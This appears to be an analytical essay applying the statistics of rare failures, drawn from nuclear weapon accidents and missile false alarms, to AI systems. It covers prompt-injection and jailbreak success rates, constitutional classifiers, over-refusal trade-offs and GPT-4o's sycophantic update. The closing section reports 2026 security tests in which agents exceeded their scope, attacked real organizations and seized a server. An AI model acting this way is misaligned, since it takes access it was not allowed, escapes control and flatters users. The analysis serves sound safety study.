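Officials knew of the risk before the flights became routine. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described accidental nuclear detonation of the new sealed weapons as a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that its probability "approaches zero". But Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that if the conventional explosive went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium, and the authorities might have to evacuate people and clean up. That is essentially what happened in the accidents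 in Spain and Greenland, the only two on the official list that spread nuclear material widely.

The Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968. The Department of Defense gives three reasons: the accidents, particularly Palomares and Thule; the rising cost; and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Some bombers stayed on ground alert.

Of the 32 accidents on the list, 31 happened between 1950 and 1968, and 27 of those involved aircraft. At that rate there would have been about 20 more by 1980, but there was only one, at Damascus, and it did not involve an aircraft. Better warheads can't explain the drop, because the first bomb with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety did not enter service until 1977. The main change seems to have been that armed bombers flew much less. The end of airborne alert was probably not the only cause of the drop, since many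 of the earlier crashes happened on ferry or training flights and missiles were taking over part of the bombers' work.

### What zero detonations can prove

The zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence, shows how much the accident record can support.

| What is counted | Cases without a nuclear detonation | Highest probability per case |
|---|---|---|
| All listed accidents | 32 | 8.9% |
| Listed accidents with a complete weapon | 16 | 17% |
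| Complete weapons in those accidents | at least 29 | 9.8% |
| Accidents and incidents, 1957–67 | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Cases needed to support the Walske limit | about 3 million | 0.0001% |

The official list is consistent with a risk about 90,000 times the Walske limit for accidents. At the old pace of one or two accidents a year, three million accidents would take roughly two million years.

The second row is a fairer count than the first because it leaves out incomplete weapons. It includes a 1968 accident in the Atlantic whose details are withheld from the list. The third row leaves out that accident and uses the Pentagon's choice of denominator, but weapons in the same fire or crash are not independent trials. The National Security Archive describes a concern in the 1960s and 1970s, known as "POPCORN", that the accidental detonation of one weapon might set off others stored or carried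 nearby. If a bomber's bombs would probably survive or fail together, its crash counts as little more than one trial.

The bound for the 1,000 incidents looks much tighter, but most of them put little stress on the weapon, so they provide very little evidence about what happens in a burning bomber. Adding foreign accidents would not help much either. If the Soviet Union and other states had another 100 accidents with complete weapons and no nuclear explosion, the bound would still be about 2.6%, down from 17%.

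Everyday conditions provide far more exposure, but the limit is also stricter. Published stockpile totals suggest that the United States has accumulated roughly a million weapon-years. With no accidental detonations in that time, the upper bound on the risk is about three in a million per weapon-year, or about nine in 100,000 over a 30-year life. The Walske limit for normal environments is far lower, at one in a billion.

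In the mid-1970s a formal review found that engineers could not predict when some weapons would detonate in an accident, or even show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". According to the National Security Archive, which published a Sandia history of the period, senior officials nevertheless decided that it was acceptable to do more studies and make gradual improvements because no accidental detonation had occurred. By then the official list contained at most 15 accidents with a complete weapon. Such a record cannot rule out an 18% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next such accident.

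None of the listed accidents happened after 1980, and none involved a weapon with the modern system of strong and weak links, so the record also contains no evidence of how the weapons now in service would behave in a severe accident. They are almost certainly much safer than the older ones, as Schlosser agrees, but the evidence for this comes from component tests and the argument that their safeguards fail independently.

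### False warnings

Warheads and launch crews mostly wait, but the network that watches for an enemy attack works all the time. In 1980, after several false alarms, two US senators investigated it. In Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they explain that satellites look for the heat of a missile launch while ground radars track the missile itself. When anything ambiguous appears, duty officers at four command posts hold a conference by telephone, and each higher level brings in more senior people. The senators counted the conferences from January 1979 to June 1980:

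| Conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, which includes the President | 0 |

The officers thus held about seven routine conferences a day and evaluated a possible threat about every four days. The four threat assessments had different causes. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. In November, simulated attack data got into the computers of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be on an unusual course. In June, a computer chip failed.

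The November alarm was the most realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack. According to the Arms Control Association, bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radars detected nothing. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, later complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent.

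The failure of June 3, 1980, came from a feature meant to improve reliability. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When a computer chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the officers decided that the warning was false, because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers made no sense and each command post was seeing a different attack. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration, reproduced the fault and caused a second alert.

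NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending, which it previously could not see. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This made a false alert less likely but would briefly delay a real one.

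The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that people had corrected the machine's mistake. But they were less sure that the same officers would have recognized a real attack after a stream of false data. That doubt concerns the always requirement, and the record of false alarms provides no evidence on it. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false warnings had continued after the repairs.

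On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. American officers had usually compared several sources of data with colleagues at other command posts, but Petrov had much less information and had to decide largely by himself.

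In about 65 years of missile warning, no country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning. That record puts the risk below about 5% a year at 95% confidence, which is not very reassuring. The thousands of daily alarms don't lower that figure, because it depends on the number of years without such a launch.

### Who is left to study the record

Another objection to inferring safety from a clean record is that an all-out nuclear war started by a false warning might have left few people to write about it. Historians would therefore find a record without such a war whether the risk had been high or low.

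Suppose the risk was so high that only 5% of possible histories avoided catastrophe. If historians survived in every history, only 5% of them would find a clean record, so finding one would be strong evidence against a risk that high. If they survived in half of the histories with a catastrophe, about 10% of surviving historians would find a clean record. If they survived in only one in a hundred, 84% would, and the record would provide almost no evidence about the risk.

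The objection is therefore weak for a single accidental explosion. A detonation at Goldsboro might have killed very large numbers of people, but historians elsewhere would have recorded it. The objection would matter more if such an explosion had been mistaken for an attack, a possibility Sandia's engineers already feared in 1959. It is strongest for a launch on false warning, where the clean record is already thin.

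Critics of the argument reply that survival is evidence of safety. Imagine 100 worlds with no risk and 100 risky worlds, of which only five escape a war that kills everyone. Of the 105 worlds that still have historians, 100 had no risk, so a historian who finds a clean record should still conclude that the risk was probably low. The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, and philosophers have not settled the question. Either way, survivorship can only weaken the inference to safety, and the ordinary bound was already too loose to support the Pentagon's limits.

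### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two theories of organizations give different explanations for why the worst nuclear accidents have not happened. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because they add more parts and interactions.

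Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini were more hopeful in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). With colleagues, they studied air traffic control, an electric power company and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, where dangerous work leads to remarkably few disasters. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a willingness to let junior staff make decisions when the pace picks up.

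Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety*. He had expected the optimists' theory to fit better, but after studying the files he concluded that Perrow's fitted more closely. One of his examples is the bomber crash at Thule. The bomber was there to watch over the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken line. If one of its bombs had exploded nearby, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for the start of a war, the kind of error the flight was meant to prevent.

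La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organization could prevent every accident, which narrows the disagreement. Few people on either side think the risk is zero or that a disaster will happen next year.

The absence of a nuclear explosion in these accidents barely helps to choose between Perrow's view and the optimists' view. Suppose Perrow's view implies a 1% chance of a nuclear detonation in each accident with a complete weapon, and the optimists' view implies a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of no detonation in 16 accidents is then about 85% under Perrow's view and almost 100% under the optimists'. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the optimists' view a probability of about 54%.

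The accident details are more informative, and they mostly support Perrow and Sagan. At Goldsboro one structural failure triggered several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. In 1980 a test message became a false warning. Nobody had foreseen either sequence. Secrecy also slowed learning. Sandia's leading safety engineers never saw the long list of accidents, and the Air Force kept flying armed bombers for two years after Palomares.

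The optimists' best evidence is the warning system. Like the organizations La Porte studied, it gave its staff regular practice and feedback, since officers handled several ambiguous signals a day and could compare their judgments with what actually happened. When the chip failed, they recognized the error within minutes, and engineers found the faulty chip within days. Crews who guard warheads rarely get such feedback because, as the Minot flight showed, years of careless work can produce the same uneventful record as years of careful work.

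## How AI failures accumulate with every use

A popular AI system has so many users that even a very rare failure happens to somebody every week. Its developers often find out within days, so they get feedback that crews guarding warheads lack.

### From a small share to a weekly number

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

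These small shares represent many people when multiplied by the number of users. OpenAI (2025) put that number at more than 800 million a week at its developer conference earlier that month, where chief executive Sam Altman gave the figure on stage on October 6 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists company announcements in which the number reaches 1.2 billion in September and October 2026. OpenAI was still reporting more than 1.2 billion in December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

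| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People per week at 800 million users | People per week at 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is an extrapolation, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer shares. In October 2026 it released its first figures on teenagers, but they measure time spent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users use it for more than three hours without a break.

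These numbers count demands, meaning people in trouble to whom ChatGPT has to respond well, rather than failures. The number of failures also depends on how often ChatGPT responds badly, and OpenAI has published no such rate for ordinary traffic. It did estimate that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If that improvement lasted and the shares of users in trouble stayed the same, then with 1.5 times as many users, the weekly number of bad responses would be 0.35 × 1.5, or about 53%, of what it was before the update, so growth in use would have cancelled more than a quarter of the improvement.

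The chance of a failure also grows with each response in a conversation. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses at the 99% rate would have a 39% chance of containing at least one bad response. They probably aren't independent, since a chatbot that has started to go along with a dangerous idea is more likely to continue. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more bad responses in each.

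Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may show the same signs for months. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so adding the rows counts some people twice. It also warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms, which can make up much of the count when events are rare. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether the chatbot's responses were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

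The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal. The Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since retired. Digital Trends points out that such associations don't establish a cause. Many other cases may also have gone unreported.

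Outsiders can do little to narrow this range. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the ignorance on deliberate secrecy by the large technology companies. Independent tests help, but they are small. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, set up more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT's version for teenagers. It reported that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide or self-harm often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. A test this small can reveal a fault, but it can't show how many families the fault affects.

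### Repeated attempts on one target

In the mental health example, failures add up across many users. They also add up for a single user when someone is trying to cause them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. An attacker who fails can usually try again.

Some developers now measure this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. In September Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a version of the benchmark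 with 37 scenarios instead of 28.

Older models were much easier to attack with prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, according to VentureBeat. The last column below gives the success rate that the accumulation formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, predicts from the rate for one attempt.

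| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026 benchmark) | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September 2026 benchmark) | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026 benchmark) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026 benchmark) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
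| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

The formula is roughly right for the most robust models, where rounding alone could explain some of the gap, but its predictions are far too high for the weaker ones. This is probably because p averages over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts will almost always succeed, but this will happen in only about half the scenarios. Opus 4.5's 63% after 100 attempts fits this pattern.

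A target that resists one attacker may not resist a better one. Gray Swan also runs an automated attacker that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and at least once in 27 scenarios. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. A warhead's switch has a particular failure rate in a fire of a given temperature. An AI model's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker too, so it can rise as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

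An attack with a low success rate per attempt can also have a high success rate per target. With an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material, the weaker attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 0.09% of attempts, but still broke five of the 40 scenarios at least once. A company that runs an agent on one valuable system should look at the rate per scenario, while a provider estimating total successful attacks across millions of users needs the rate per attempt. VentureBeat compared mid-2026 safety documents and found that Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta did not show the increase.

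Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than reality, because the automated attackers train on the same scenarios they are scored on and because, in practice, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both points are fair for an attack on one organization but weaker for an attack on many targets. As Anthropic also notes, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. Each victim sees only one of the thousand attempts, so the repetition is harder to detect.

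In one of the best results, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 as a browser agent succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the zero-failure bound on the success rate is about 0.27%. But the ten attempts in a scenario resemble one another, so 110 is arguably the fairer count, which gives a bound of 2.7%. Even a bound of 0.27% would allow up to 2,700 successes in every million encounters with attacks as good as these.

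### Self-driving cars, where somebody counts the miles

Chatbot companies rarely publish exposure data that outsiders can use. Self-driving cars are easier to assess because the mile is the accepted unit of exposure and their accident rate can be compared with that of human drivers.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet that had never killed anybody would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

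If one death occurs, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks as the square root of the count grows. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
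|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing for them takes about a seventieth of the mileage. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would need other methods as well. Their estimates depend on the driver staying the same throughout, but a self-driving company changes its software many times in 275 million miles.

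Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has passed the mileage needed to assess injury rates. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of September 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers an earlier part of this record. It found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

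Most of the researchers work for Waymo, and critics object to the human baseline. It includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, and a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a stricter comparison. Ordinary cars are also older on average than Waymo's and lack some of their safety equipment. But people often don't report minor crashes to the police, while federal rules require Waymo to report almost every crash, so a naive comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. Researchers can correct for this only by estimating how many crashes go unreported.

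For injuries, the difference is probably too large for these objections to explain away. Using careful drivers in new cars as the baseline would shrink it, but those drivers would have to be several times safer than the average driver to eliminate it. The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the human rate used by Kalra and Paddock, we would expect about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of causing none.

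Fatality comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted, and with so few deaths, including or excluding one crash can change the result completely. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's published comparisons include crashes regardless of who was to blame, which avoids arguments about fault but mixes crashes caused by its cars with crashes caused by other people.

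### One model, many users

An error in a self-driving car's software can recur in every car that runs it, whereas other drivers need not repeat one person's misjudgment. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which made the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move. Waymo later recalled the software in all 444 cars in its fleet.

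The pattern has recurred on a larger scale. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases, several of them after Waymo had issued a software fix. In December the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. That same month a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. The software could handle a dark junction, but it sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote worker, and too many requests arrived at once. All the cars relied on the same small group of workers, a common cause of failure that normal driving had not exposed.

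A single fault in a chatbot can reach far more people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March, by OpenAI's count. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, which took about a day.

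OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Engineers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, so adding more people would not have exposed the problem.

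For faults like this, the relevant exposure is the number of updates. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that harms one user in 1,000, and 1.2 billion people use it. An update would harm 12,000 people on average, but 99 updates out of 100 would harm nobody, and the other would harm 1.2 million. A developer that had shipped 50 versions without such a flaw could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the chance per version was below about 6%. The billions of conversations behind those 50 versions would not lower that bound, because they are not independent tests of the next version.

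Developers can also create a common cause of failure by adding a safeguard. Anthropic screens requests to its newest models for dangerous cyber and biology content and passes some of them to an older model. In the 40 coding scenarios, this screening sent 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker automated attacker succeeded in 9.77% of the cases passed to Opus 4.8 and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Fable 5 and Opus 5 used the same fallback, so all three newer models were exposed to Opus 4.8's weakness.

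The cases that reached Fable 5.1 directly may have been easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that it would have resisted the rest. On Gray Swan's broader benchmark, where the screening sent on far fewer requests, the two routes were about equally robust. Still, the coding result resembles what happened with the W47 warhead, whose safing device was meant to prevent one kind of failure but caused another across the whole type.

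Sharing one model also makes faults easier to fix. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update from all users in about a day, and Waymo can send a repair to every car without calling them in. By contrast, replacing the W47's primary meant bringing warheads back from the fleet. The faults that last longest in AI systems are therefore likely to be those that users don't notice or don't mind, such as flattery, or those that occur too rarely to form a pattern.

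### Incident counts without a denominator

Several organizations try to count AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near harm, mostly from the press. Its yearly total, published in Stanford University's AI Index, rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find such events in news coverage. The monitor has recently registered several hundred a month, as many as the database registers in a year.

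Both trackers cover the same world, so most of the difference must come from what they search and what they count as one event. A single entry may concern one forged photograph, a chatbot that upset thousands of people, or AI agents that broke into outside organizations' systems, as happened several times in 2026.

From 2023 to 2025 the database's yearly total grew by a factor of about 2.4. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a factor of nine, from 100 million in November 2023 to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to IT之家's series. Together these figures imply that incidents per user fell by almost three-quarters, but that ratio isn't meaningful because many incidents involve cars, face recognition or faked videos and have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The number of users is also a poor measure of exposure if each one now sends more messages or hands over riskier tasks.

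The numerator is just as doubtful. Journalists report what is new, so they may lose interest in a kind of failure as it becomes common, or start looking for it after one famous case. Hardly any of the people in OpenAI's weekly estimates will appear in a database of incidents. If the databases record one serious case in 100 one year and one in 50 the next, their totals will double even if the number of serious cases stays the same. The total can therefore rise whether AI is becoming safer, more dangerous or neither.

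Waymo's record is more informative because, unlike these trackers, it has a definition of the event, a legal duty to report it and a count of the miles driven. Chatbot developers already have much of the equivalent information for their own products. They know how many messages they handle, and OpenAI has shown that it can estimate how many involve a person in danger. It has not published how often the answers were bad in ordinary use.

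## AI agents that must act when authorized and never otherwise

A chatbot can help with something it should refuse, such as making a nerve agent, or refuse something harmless, such as a medical student's question about how nerve agents affect the body. Developers call these errors harmful compliance and over-refusal, and they correspond to the "never" and "always" halves of the nuclear requirement. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, because a chatbot can refuse every request or answer every request.

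An AI agent that must finish its task and stay within its authorized scope can fail at both by breaking into a computer it had no permission to access and still not finishing the task.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Many developers place a filter between the user and the model. The filter scores each request by how harmful it looks and refuses everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones that resemble them, so with a given filter, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

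Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of wrongful refusals blocks many legitimate requests for each harmful one. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests, it blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every harmful one it receives. The table shows how a hypothetical filter handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The scores of legitimate and harmful requests form two bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart.

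| Share of legitimate requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered, out of 100 | Legitimate requests refused per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 | 505 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 8 | 54 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 24 | 7 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 46 | 1 |

As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Raising the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.5% stops 16 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more legitimate ones, or about 280 for each harmful request stopped. Raising it again to 5% stops only seven more and blocks another 45,000, or more than 6,000 for each. The second increase makes sense only if one harmful answer does more than 6,000 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal. Working instructions for a chemical weapon could do that much damage, but most of what chatbots refuse would not.

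A better filter reduces both wrongful refusals and missed harmful requests. If the centres of the curves were five standard deviations apart, a filter that refused 0.5% of legitimate requests would let through about one harmful request instead of eight. A developer can also use different thresholds for different people. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If one request in 100 from such users is harmful, a 0.5% false-refusal rate blocks only one legitimate request for every two harmful ones.

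### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually full figures for this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They focused on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

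The researchers began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted ones. A language model generated example conversations for both lists, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

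The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the classifier had flagged the answer. A software error in the mechanism that should then have stopped the output let up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, reach participants.

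The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests, so the researchers trained a second version. In an automated test, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The evidence from human attackers comes from the prototype, so it does not show how well the second version, with its acceptable refusal rate, would resist them.

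Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could defeat the older design by splitting harmful material into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Their replacement reads each answer together with the question. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The first classifier refuses nothing itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

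| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% (estimate) |
| Legitimate requests refused per harmful one, at 1 in 10,000 | 38 | 5 |
| Human attackers | over 3,000 hours on the prototype, no universal jailbreak | over 1,700 hours, no universal jailbreak |

The 1% is an estimate from the researchers' comparisons. At first, reading questions and answers together made the system use about 50% more compute than the old one, but later changes cut its compute use by a factor of 40. The refusal rate comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything.

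The gain in protection is less certain than the savings. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on an early version of the new one. At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up two or fewer about one time in five by chance alone. Expert attackers with automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for a later intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort.

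### Refusals since then

Outside testers have also found that safeguards are improving but can still be beaten. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable. In February 2026, AISI (2026) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

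Over-refusal varies a great deal, even among one company's models. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares how often three of Anthropic's models refused to deal with toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Opus 4.8 seems better at telling toxins from harmless sequences, because it refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. However, a refusal does not show that a model recognized a danger, since the model may decline any request on the topic.

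*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a test in which a safeguard called SAGE made a Gemini model refuse 76–100% of harmless prompts, while using less computing power than an alternative that better distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also shows that the false-refusal rate depends mainly on how much the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and warns against treating the rate on deliberately difficult prompts as the rate for ordinary use.

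That explains how the same company can report 0.05% for its classifiers and 38% for a model on biological sequences. But a low average can hide a serious problem for a few people. A rate of 0.05% means five refusals in 10,000 requests. If one request in 1,000 comes from legitimate work on toxins, those five refusals could be half of the toxin researchers' ten requests.

### Agents outside their scope in 2026

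An agent can exceed its scope even when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Most of the known cases in 2026 happened during security tests, in which a developer tells an agent to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off some safeguards to learn what the model can do. In several of these tests, agents attacked real organizations.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When the public learned of the AI's role |
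|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13, after warning signs from May | July 19 | July 21 |
| Claude models entered three organizations' systems | April onwards | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Agents in AISI's tests targeted outsiders | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server in May, and some had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the server out, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests on July 7.

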